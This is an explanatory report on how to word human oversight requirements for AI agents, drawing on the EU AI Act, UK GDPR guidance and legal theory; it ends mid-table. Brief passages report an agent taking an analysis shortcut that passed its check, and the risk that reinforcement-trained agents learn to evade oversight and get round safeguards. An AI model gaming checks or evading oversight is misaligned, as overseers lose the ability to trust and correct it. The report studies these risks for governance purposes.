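# Writing oversight requirements for AI agents: lists of unacceptable failures or standards of adequacy

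## Oversight of AI agents and two ways to require it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps, with little instruction between them. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent given a goal can search records, run code, send messages and move money without being told in what order. Human oversight of an agent means that people watch what it does and can correct, stop or undo its actions.

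The European Union and several other jurisdictions require human oversight of some AI systems by law, and many organisations require it of themselves. Such a requirement can take either of two forms. An adequacy standard states what the oversight must achieve, for instance that it must be "effective" or "meaningful". A list of disqualifying conditions states facts that make an oversight arrangement unacceptable whatever its other merits, such as the lack of any way to stop the agent. An oversight arrangement is all the people, tools, permissions and procedures through which an organisation oversees one deployed agent.

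Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the word "agent" has no agreed definition and uses it for any AI system with tools that let it act. This definition would include a program that makes one database query on request. The number of steps matters for oversight because a mistake in an early step can affect all the later ones before anyone looks.

### What overseeing an agent involves

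*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight that grew out of a cross-disciplinary seminar in 2025. Under this definition, oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation gives somebody the job and trains them for it. Several people often share the job, with one checking single outputs while another looks for a slow decline in the system's performance. They monitor the system and intervene, and their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding level requires a person to take over when the system fails, while the most demanding requires them to override wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone.

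The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to oversight at different moments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, lists approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions, stepping in during execution, inspecting the finished work and investigating an incident.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the positions a person can hold in oversight by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the system stops and waits for them, and a switch if it goes ahead unless somebody objects. When a system is too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, a person can still set limits on what it may do, review its behavior and revise those limits. A mandatory sign-off makes the signer a gate even if they sign carelessly, so Baum and Laux treat the right position as usually necessary for effective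 oversight, but not sufficient.

### An invented example

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 400 supplier invoices a day. Nobody can recall a payment after one hour, and one reviewer has six hours a day for checking. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

In six hours, a reviewer who looked at all 400 invoices would have 54 seconds for each. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each could check 72 of them, or 18 per cent, and the other 328 would go out unexamined. Review can also come too late. If a payment leaves at midnight and becomes final at one in the morning, a reviewer who starts at nine can record an error but can't reverse the payment.

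The reviewer is currently a switch. The company could make the reviewer a gate by requiring approval before every payment. That would deal with the midnight payment but would not change the 54 seconds.

### Why it is hard

Agents produce more text than people can read. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh cite a trial of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read. If the invoice agent produced a log a tenth as long for each payment, the reviewer would have 54 seconds to do about three minutes of reading.

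Some actions are also irreversible. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' traffic and found that about 8,000 of them, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible, typically emails to customers. The figure is rough because the company's own model classified each call in isolation. It is also an average over many kinds of work, so it is a poor guide to the risk at the invoice company, where every payment becomes final within the hour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the traditional remedies, emergency stops and rollbacks, may not work on agents, and that effective oversight can remove much of the autonomy that made the agent worth using.

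In the same sample, 73 per cent of calls appeared to have some form of human involvement. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and does not conclude that people are giving up on oversight. In its coding product, Claude Code, experienced users let the agent run without manual approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, against roughly 20 per cent for newer users. But they also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent. This is decent evidence that experienced users are watching. It does not show how much they miss, because the study counted interruptions and not the faults that should have prompted them.

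Repeated approval also tires people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, human review caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

Even an attentive reviewer may miss an agent's mistake by checking only its output. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was close to the true mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed.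 The team members were specialists whose job was to test the agent, yet they found the shortcut only when they went back through its steps.

### Control, oversight and the human in the loop

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that people use "oversight" to mean two different things. The first, which they call control, is operational. It prevents failures before or while the system acts, for example through a programmed limit or a person who can shut the system down. The second, which is oversight in their narrower sense, happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance. It is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give somebody a reason to avoid the next one. They call the two together "supervision", which is close to the ordinary, wider meaning of human oversight given at the start.

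The distinction between control and oversight matters because detecting a failure does not by itself prevent harm. In the invoice company, a cap on payment size is control, while a monthly audit is oversight. The reviewer does some of both, but spotting a bad payment saves the money only if the payment can still be recalled. Manheim and Homewood make the more general point that supervision fails when harm occurs before a person can understand what is happening and react.

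The boundary between overseeing a system and being part of it is not sharp, as they concede. An inspector at the end of a production line can count as an outside overseer of the line or as one part of a larger system that includes a human, and management decides which description to use. A requirement that depended on the label would therefore be easy to satisfy by relabelling, so it is safer to ask what the inspector can see and what the inspector can stop.

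Manheim and Homewood also hold that a company does not show its supervision is meaningful by saying it has a "human in the loop". Some systems include a person only to approve what the computer has already determined, and are not designed to take account of that person's judgement. The company has to make a case that its supervision is meaningful, which may form part of a wider safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). It should identify the risks, the method of supervision, the conditions the method depends on and the ways it can fail. For some systems no such case will succeed, and the company should then acknowledge that meaningful supervision is not possible.

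They also suggest multiplying coverage × detection × remediation as a crude measure where nothing better is available. The reviewer who picks 72 of the 400 invoices at random has a coverage of 0.18. Even with this human in the loop, the company stops only 18 per cent of bad payments on average if the reviewer recognises every bad payment in the sample and recalls it in time. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the figure is 0.18 × 0.5 × 1, or 9 per cent.

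### One demand in two forms

From their fieldwork and from earlier writing on oversight, Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight:

- Knowledge: users understand what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: they can see and interpret its intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its final output.
- Control: they can direct its work, for example by restricting its tools and data or by forbidding certain actions.
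- Intervention: they can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three components, since a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders favoured intervention and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Their cases illustrate the components well but do not test whether having all four prevents more harm than lacking one.

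The four components form an adequacy standard because they require "adequate" knowledge, "sufficient" observation, "meaningful" control and "timely" intervention, and someone has to decide what each adjective means for each deployment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a different standard, under which an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (access to the relevant information), self-control and fitting intentions. Both standards cover power and information, but only the second covers whether the reviewer intends to do the job properly, so a bored or conflicted reviewer could pass the first and fail the second.

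Now take timely intervention and write it both ways for the invoice company.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Adequacy standard | The reviewer must be able to intervene in time. |
| Disqualifying condition | The arrangement is unacceptable if any payment can become final before a person with the power to recall it has had an opportunity to examine it. |

To apply the condition, an assessor needs the times of the payments, the recall deadline and the reviewer's hours. If the agent pays at midnight and nobody is on duty, the arrangement fails, regardless of training or the quality of the software. Under the standard, the company could argue that most payments go out during the day, that the overnight ones are small, and that suppliers usually return money paid in error. A reasonable assessor might accept these arguments, perhaps correctly.

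But suppose the company moves every payment into the reviewer's six hours and shows the reviewer each one for 54 seconds. The disqualifying condition no longer applies, because somebody has had an opportunity to examine every payment, but the reviewer may still catch almost nothing. An assessor applying the standard could object that 54 seconds is not enough, while one with only the condition would have no basis for that objection.

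Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every action sequence and failure of an agent in advance, because agents are designed to be flexible. Listing disqualifying conditions is a smaller job, because they describe only how the people, tools and procedures around the agent can fail. For example, a payment made at midnight with nobody on duty is the same failure whatever the agent got wrong. It is less clear whether anyone can complete such a list.

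### The question

This report compares lists of unacceptable failures with standards of adequacy by asking which catches more bad oversight and what each misses. It also compares the work of writing each requirement and checking oversight arrangements against it, and the sound arrangements each would forbid if its conditions were badly written.

No single work appears to address the whole question, and the debate is spread across fields that rarely cite one another: legal theory on rules and standards, safety engineering on finding hazards, and experimental psychology on what reviewers miss. The closest is a short position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), which compares checklists with empirical tests that measure whether overseers working with a system detect its errors. Checklists are cheap but can certify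 oversight that does not work. Tests give real evidence, but they require money and expertise, and the results may not apply in another setting. The paper favours some combination of the two, for instance a test where the checklist leaves the answer unclear.

That comparison settles only part of the question, because it is about methods of checking, and its sample checklist items are things that must be present, such as a stop button, rather than failures that must be absent. Langer and colleagues warn most sharply about adequacy standards. Without concrete and testable criteria, they write, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. They have in mind Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems.

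## How current rules on human oversight are worded

People writing an oversight requirement can borrow clauses from the EU's AI Act, British data protection law and international guidance for banks. Most of these clauses mix lists of unacceptable failures with standards of adequacy, and a sentence that reads like a fixed test often depends on one adjective that somebody still has to interpret.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

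Article 14 covers only "high-risk" AI systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas listed in Annex III. These areas include recruitment, creditworthiness, education and the administration of justice.

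The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as amended to July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) builds these measures in or specifies them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). These three paragraphs set a standard of adequacy, but they give no way to tell whether spending 54 seconds on each invoice is effective oversight.

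Paragraph 4 looks more like a list. The people who do the overseeing must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits properly, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
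- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The listed items are all things that must be present, but the opening qualifier weakens even the most concrete of them. An assessor can quickly check for a stop button, but a provider that left one out could still argue that it would have been inappropriate or disproportionate. The items on understanding and interpretation depend on how their adverbs are read. The item on automation bias requires only awareness, and a reviewer can know that people over-trust software and still over-trust it. A longer list would not solve the problem, since Langer and colleagues see no end to the requirements one could add about a reviewer's skills or working hours.

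Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI, calls Article 14 a capability standard because it requires a human to be able to override the system, rather than to be present. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk take the same approach, so adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. A regulator cannot easily observe this ability, only that the deployer assigned and trained someone, which Bauer considers a poor proxy. He cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance.

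Paragraph 5 instead defines an unacceptable failure. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An auditor can count the confirmations in a log, and acting on only one is a failure however good the software or the reviewer is.

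Even this clause contains a standard, because somebody must decide what competence is "necessary". The two-person rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Border control is a common use of biometric identification, so legislators can waive the Act's clearest failure condition in an area where it would often matter.

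### The deployer's duties and the new dates

Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that runs the system. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the main ones. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, and assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. It must also make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

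Most of these are also standards. The duty to suspend comes closest to a fixed consequence for a stated condition, but the condition is a fault in the AI system, so inattentive reviewers would not trigger it if the system worked properly. Neither article specifies how many reviewers a deployer needs or how long each should spend on a case.

No high-risk system has to meet these requirements yet. For the Annex III uses, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and moved that date to 2 December 2027. The Annex I products now have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, expects that if anything determines whether oversight is real before late 2027, it will be contracts between providers and their clients.

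### What the draft standard and the Spanish guide add

The Act leaves much of the detail to European technical standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, that standard becomes a safe harbour, meaning that a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Early in 2026, the draft of that part was titled "Logging, transparency and human oversight", and much published advice still cites it for oversight, so a drafter can easily consult the wrong document. The May draft is still relevant to oversight in one respect, because it covers recording the people involved in reviews for remote biometric systems, and an auditor of the two-person rule would need that record.

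Human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published as a draft in August. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes several matters that Article 14 does not mention: the "reaction timeframe", overload, tests for automation bias, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. In the invoice company, the reaction timeframe would be the hour in which somebody can still recall a payment, and overload would come from the 400 invoices.

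The draft also separates three kinds of measure: review after the event, intervention when an alert sounds, and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A clause on biometric systems covers technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed identifications, which suggests a block in the software, whereas Article 14(5) contains only a prohibition. According to DIN, public comment on the draft closed on 7 October, so the text may still change.

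Spain's AI supervisory agency had meanwhile published its own guide (AESIA, 2025). The guide is not legally binding, but it turns several of the Act's abilities into things an organisation can do and record. To deal with automation bias, it proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system is made to produce wrong outputs to test whether reviewers notice. In the agency's example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The mode is only for test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The agency sets no pass mark, so an organisation whose reviewers did badly on the test could still have followed the guide.

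For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action beforehand, even when the volume is high. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act and reversing its mistakes later, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. Whichever an organisation chooses, it must have a way to deactivate the system immediately. Prior validation is sensible for insulin but much less suitable for 400 payments a day, and the agency itself concedes that high volume often makes it impossible to approve every action.

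A less prominent recommendation may be more useful to an assessor. The system should record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. Anyone can then work out how often the reviewer changes the proposed action. If the reviewer never does, the system may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. An assessor cannot tell which from the log alone, but can use it to decide where to investigate.

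### A failure defined by an adjective

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The clause describes a failure, the absence of meaningful involvement, and attaches a legal result to it. But an assessor must decide what "meaningful" requires before identifying that failure, which is the same kind of judgement that "effective" calls for in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

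The legal effect is also milder than the wording suggests. A solely automated decision with significant effects on a person used to be unlawful unless an exception applied. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains that an organisation may now make such decisions if it puts safeguards in place. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use especially sensitive data are still generally prohibited, with narrow exceptions. For other decisions, the lack of human involvement triggers these duties but does not make the arrangement unacceptable. The EU's GDPR still restricts automated decisions, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to that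 restriction.

The ICO has tried to specify what makes human involvement "meaningful". *Meaningful human involvement*, which it published as part of a review of recruitment, bases this on whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Involvement is not meaningful if the person simply applies the system's result without considering whether it was right. The draft guidance of March 2026 has a longer, non-exhaustive list of criteria. For example, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reviewers should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

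Under the guidance, designing or configuring the system never counts as meaningful involvement on its own, because that work happens before there is any decision to influence. This is a true rule, which an assessor can apply without weighing anything.

ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision will look for human involvement at the wrong point. In its example, a hospital system sorts incoming patients by urgency. If nobody reviews the sorting, the triage is a solely automated decision, even if a doctor later treats every patient with care. This warning matters at least as much for agents.

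The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation ran until 29 May 2026, and ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is ready. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final text before the end of the year. A statutory code of practice is to follow, under regulations that another law firm, Burges Salmon (2026), dates to 12 May. A drafter who copies the criteria now should expect them to change.

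### What the recruitment review found

The review examined whether human involvement in hiring decisions was "meaningful" in practice. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The evidence indicated that the tools were often making the decisions.

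A case study in the ICO's report shows how one hiring process can have meaningful human involvement for successful candidates but not for rejected ones. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all. The manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. It expects meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or else the full safeguards.

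The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO writes of "most" and "many" without giving a count, so the review can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It is better evidence that organisations tend to find their own involvement meaningful when they judge it by their procedures, such as a dashboard and a training course.

Survey figures in the ICO's impact assessment support the same conclusion. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 84 per cent reported checking its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the red candidates in the case study would presumably have counted as checked. The assessment also estimates that 1 per cent of British businesses use automated decision-making, and says the figure is low partly because many systems keep some human involvement. The ICO's recruitment review,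 published on the same day as the draft guidance, gives a reason to doubt that explanation, because if employers call a system decision support when it is making the decisions, the true share is higher.

### Tick-the-box oversight in finance

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, issued twelve draft "sound practices" for AI in June 2026. The Board wants oversight to be "meaningful", with "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", as opposed to nominal or "tick-the-box". "Incentive" adds to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). A reviewer whose bonus depends on paying suppliers promptly may have all of those abilities and still have a reason to let a doubtful invoice through.

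The Board names the failure but does not say how to recognise it. Shankar S objects in *Response to Consultation* that a bank could adopt all twelve practices on paper and still be unable to show that oversight had operated for any particular decision. The objection is fair, although the Board calls its text a menu and says it does not intend to set an international standard.

Shankar S, a governance and risk adviser, proposes that the institution check whether three things are each independent of the system under oversight: the signal that calls in a human, the information the human receives and the power to interrupt. In one of the Board's examples, a person steps in when the AI reports low confidence, so no one is called when the AI is confidently wrong. In another, customer-service staff intervene only when software detects frustration in a customer's messages. If any of the three is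 not independent, Shankar proposes that the institution treat the arrangement as part of the system and make up for the missing oversight in some other way.

This is closer to a disqualifying condition for agents than anything Shankar S quotes from the Board's own text, but the drafter has to define "independent". Many arrangements now in use would fail the test if it excludes reviewers who read the agent's own account of its work. The test would be much easier to pass if an unedited log of tool calls counted as independent.

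### What the texts leave unsettled for agents

Most of these rules do not apply to some agents. The AI Act does not define an agent, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do and whom they affect. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk. An agent that reads invoices, validates them and triggers payment is not, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The company using the invoice agent could dismiss its reviewer now or after December 2027 without breaching Article 14. Article 22A would rarely apply either, because it concerns significant decisions about people.

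Even when an agent does fall under the Act, Gardhouse and colleagues find the oversight duties ill-suited to a system meant to work largely without humans. They argue that the Act is implicitly designed for systems with clear boundaries, a stable risk profile and an orderly division of roles between companies. Under Article 14(3), for example, the provider is supposed to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, but a deployer may later connect the agent to tools and data that the provider never considered.

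Nannini and colleagues are more willing to work with the existing text. They argue that any standard implementing Article 14 for such systems must address the gap in oversight that opens when an agent carries out many steps on its own. They also raise the risk that an agent trained by reinforcement learning (by rewarding successful behaviour) will learn to evade oversight. None of the five abilities in Article 14(4) expressly concerns a system that works against its overseer. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. This is in effect a disqualifying condition, though the requirements they derive it from do not state it.

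The British test is also hard to apply to agents, because it refers to "the decision". A recruitment agent might search for candidates, rank them, draft the rejections and send them. A manager who approves the emails at the end may be reviewing the wrong step, like the doctor in the triage example. The ICO ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the regulator had also contacted several developers about agents getting round safeguards. The ICO's stated position is that an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance. This makes clear who is responsible, but not where in a chain of forty steps a business should put the human.

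### Who has to prove what

The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation showing that their systems meet its requirements, which VDE notes includes an assessment of the oversight measures. In Britain, organisations that deny making solely automated decisions must, in practice, show that this is true. The ICO criticised employers for being unable to consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

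The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, contains rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation that may apply after an injury. Bauer points out that one of them covers cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A provider with poor records of its oversight measures may find it hard to rebut that presumption.

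| Instrument | Form | Who must prove what | Cases the text does not list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4) | Adequacy standard with a list of required abilities | The provider documents that people can oversee the system effectively | The general duty of effective oversight still applies |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Prohibition with an exception | The provider documents measures that prevent action until two people have confirmed the identification | Only the rest of Article 14 applies |
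| AI Act, Article 26 | Mostly standards, plus a duty to suspend use | The deployer shows that it followed the instructions and assigned competent people with authority | The provider's instructions may cover them |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Defined failure that depends on "meaningful" | The organisation shows that a person had real influence over each decision | "Meaningful" still decides, because the draft criteria are not exhaustive |
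| Financial Stability Board, draft sound practices | Voluntary standard that names its opposite | Nobody has to prove anything to the Board | Each institution decides for itself |

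## Choosing between a list of failures and a standard of adequacy

The choice between a list of failures and a standard of adequacy can seem to be only a matter of grammar. "The reviewer must be able to stop the agent" rules out exactly the same arrangements as "the arrangement is unacceptable if the reviewer cannot stop the agent", and a drafter may be able to turn any requirement into a failure in the same way, by adding "not".

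### Are the two forms equivalent?

The objection is easiest to judge in symbols. Let C1, C2 and so on up to Cn stand for the facts that a requirement demands. C1 might be "the reviewer can stop the agent", and C2 "a reviewer has an opportunity to examine every payment before it becomes final". One drafter writes: accept the arrangement if and only if every C holds. Another writes: reject the arrangement if and only if at least one C fails. A rule of logic called De Morgan's law connects them:

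not (C1 and C2 and … and Cn) = (not C1) or (not C2) or … or (not Cn)

The two drafters therefore reject the same arrangements, and for these wordings the objection is correct.

Real requirements seldom contain "if and only if", however, and with a plain "if" the two wordings differ. "Accept if every C holds" makes the listed facts sufficient, so an arrangement that has them all passes whatever else is wrong with it. "Reject if any C fails" makes them necessary, but leaves open what happens to an arrangement that has them all. The invoice company that shows its reviewer every payment for 54 seconds meets both C1 and C2, so its arrangement is accepted under the first wording and left undecided under the second. The drafter has to supply a default for cases outside the list; otherwise the company will probably treat the silence as permission.

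The forms can also give different results when a fact is unknown. Suppose the company has lost its payment log for March. It fails if it must show that a reviewer could examine every payment, but passes if the assessor must find a payment that nobody could examine. In logic each C is either true or false, but an assessor often can't tell which, and the result then depends on who has the burden of proof.

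The last difference is whether strengths in one area can make up for a fault in another. An assessor judging whether oversight is effective overall will usually let them. Suppose the assessor marks training, software and the ability to stop the agent out of ten, and passes any arrangement that averages at least five. Marks of 9, 9 and 0 average 6, so the arrangement passes even though nobody can stop the agent. It would fail if being unable to stop the agent were a disqualifying condition. Weighing strengths against faults is sometimes reasonable, since a company whose overnight payments are tiny may have a good reason to leave them unwatched.

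These differences don't depend on whether a requirement is worded negatively or positively. A drafter could write a positive checklist that allows no weighing, or a list of failures that the company has to disprove. In practice, people who write "must be effective" tend to expect the company to prove it and the assessor to weigh strengths against weaknesses, while people who list failures tend to expect neither. The safest course is to state in the text what the default is, who bears the burden of proof, and whether strengths can compensate for failures.

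### Wording and precision

A list of failures isn't necessarily more precise than a standard of adequacy. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 law review article by Diver, compares three ways of saying when an airline pilot must stop flying. The first bars pilots once they turn 60. The second bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third bars anyone whose combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements appears in a set of tables. All three are prohibitions, but the first is a simple rule, the second is a vague standard, and the third is a complicated rule.

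So the drafter chooses whether to describe success or failure, and whether to settle the content now or leave it to an assessor. For the invoice agent, the four combinations might read as follows.

| | Rule: content fixed in advance | Standard: content judged later |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: what must be present | A named reviewer must approve every payment above €5,000 before it leaves. | The reviewer must have enough time to examine payments properly. |
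| Negative: what must be absent | The arrangement is unacceptable if any payment can become final while no reviewer is on duty. | The arrangement is unacceptable if the reviewer's involvement is not meaningful. |

Only the bottom-left clause makes a stated fact a disqualifying condition. The bottom-right clause sets the kind of standard found in Article 22A of the UK GDPR.

Even this sorting can mislead, because an organisation can know more about what a requirement means than its wording states. Kaplow (1997) argues in *General Characteristics of Rules* that a law is more rule-like the more of its content people can know before they act, whatever its wording. His example is a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the ban works almost like a rule that lists them. Similarly, "timely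 intervention" would work as a rule if assessors had published a guide equating "timely" with "before the recall deadline" and always followed it.

Diver judges a rule by three qualities. It is transparent if its words have an agreed meaning, accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. The birthday rule is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" seems closer to the aim, but people will interpret it differently. The tables may separate fit pilots from unfit ones, but applying them takes much more work.

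The trade-off remains even when a rule has exceptions. An exemption for older pilots who are "reasonably healthy" is vague, and one for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes tests the wrong thing. Likewise, a drafter who exempts "low-risk" payments from a disqualifying condition reintroduces a standard.

Diver also suggests testing a rule by giving invented cases to a sample of the people who will apply it. Congruence is measured by the share of answers that match the drafter's, transparency by how much the respondents agree with each other, and accessibility by how long they take. Diver regards these measures as costly and imperfect. But a test with five assessors and twenty invented oversight arrangements would cost little, and if the five disagree about a clause, it needs rewriting before a company relies on it.

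### When the cost of a rule is worth paying

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of fixing the content of a law before and after people act. Whoever writes a rule must first do the research, such as finding out which substances are hazardous and at what level. A standard postpones that research, but then each company and each court has to work out what the law requires. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar, because the same research serves every case. Kaplow would specify in advance how dry cleaners may dispose of their fluids, because many of them are small firms that could not investigate the matter themselves. A standard may be better for a substance that hardly anyone uses, since the research may never be needed.

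The point at which a rule becomes cheaper is simple to calculate. If W is the cost of writing a requirement, A the cost of applying it to one arrangement and n the number of assessments, the rule costs less in total when

n > (W for the rule − W for the standard) ÷ (A for the standard − A for the rule)

Suppose a list of disqualifying conditions takes 400 hours to write and 2 hours to apply, while an adequacy standard takes 40 hours to write and 20 to apply. The list takes 360 more hours to write but saves 18 hours per assessment, so it takes less time overall if there are more than 20 assessments. A company with one agent should probably write a standard. For a bank with 200 invoice agents in different branches, the list would take 800 hours in total and the standard 4,040.

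The figure of 200 has to refer to similar agents. If one pays invoices, another screens job applicants and a third rewrites software, each raises new questions, and a detailed list might cover only a few of them. But occasions other than formal assessments count too, because every team that sets up an agent has to interpret the requirement, even if no assessor ever visits. Kaplow points out that a legal rule can likewise guide a great many people who never come before a court.

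Kaplow accepts that expected change makes rules less valuable, but not worthless, and cites tax codes, which are detailed and often revised. Suppose the agents change every month and keeping the list current takes 60 hours a month. Each assessment with the list saves 18 hours, so four assessments a month would save more time than the revisions take. Change also creates more assessments, because a company ought to reassess its oversight when the agent gets a new model or new tools. One agent that changes monthly could need twelve assessments a year.

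A drafter can reduce the need for revision by choosing conditions that a new model will not make obsolete. A condition that names a particular tool may be out of date next month, whereas one about payments becoming final while nobody is on duty depends on the bank's recall deadline and the staff rota, which do not change when the supplier updates the agent.

Kaplow argues that a standard does not guarantee a more thorough judgement, even though it allows the assessor to consider everything, because courts have limited time and money too. Tax codes and many safety regulations distinguish more finely between cases than a jury would if simply asked what tax or precaution was appropriate. An assessor with one afternoon to decide whether oversight is "effective" may well examine fewer things than a good list contains.

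These costs apply when the organisation tries to comply. Kaplow gives tax evasion as an example of a field where setting detailed rules in advance can do harm, because people who know exactly what is prohibited can arrange their affairs to get around it.

### How organisations respond to vagueness

A vague requirement leaves an organisation to guess how much an assessor will demand. Scholars disagree about whether this makes organisations do more or less. John Calfee and Richard Craswell, and separately Steven Shavell, showed in the 1980s that it could do either. Some people take extra care to be safe, and others take less because they might get away with it. Extra care can itself be a problem in oversight, because a nervous company may demand human approval for every step, which wears reviewers out.

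Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, reviews this work and then asks how likely it is that the authorities would find people's conduct lawful. He calls this likelihood compliance. He uses it instead of asking whether people behave in the best way for society, because for many laws nobody knows what that would be. In his model, each actor chooses the position with the largest expected benefit after costs. Greater certainty generally raises compliance in his simulations. He concedes that simulations are not a proof, but the result holds under several different assumptions about the uncertainty.

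An invented example shows what this does and does not guarantee. Two companies must decide how many minutes, between three and six, a reviewer spends on each large payment. Approval of the arrangement is worth 100 units to each company. Each minute of review per payment costs the first company 3 units and the second 18, perhaps because the second makes more large payments.

| Minutes per payment | Chance that the assessor accepts | Expected net benefit, low-cost company | Expected net benefit, high-cost company |
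|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 41 | −4 |
| 4 | 80% | 68 | 8 |
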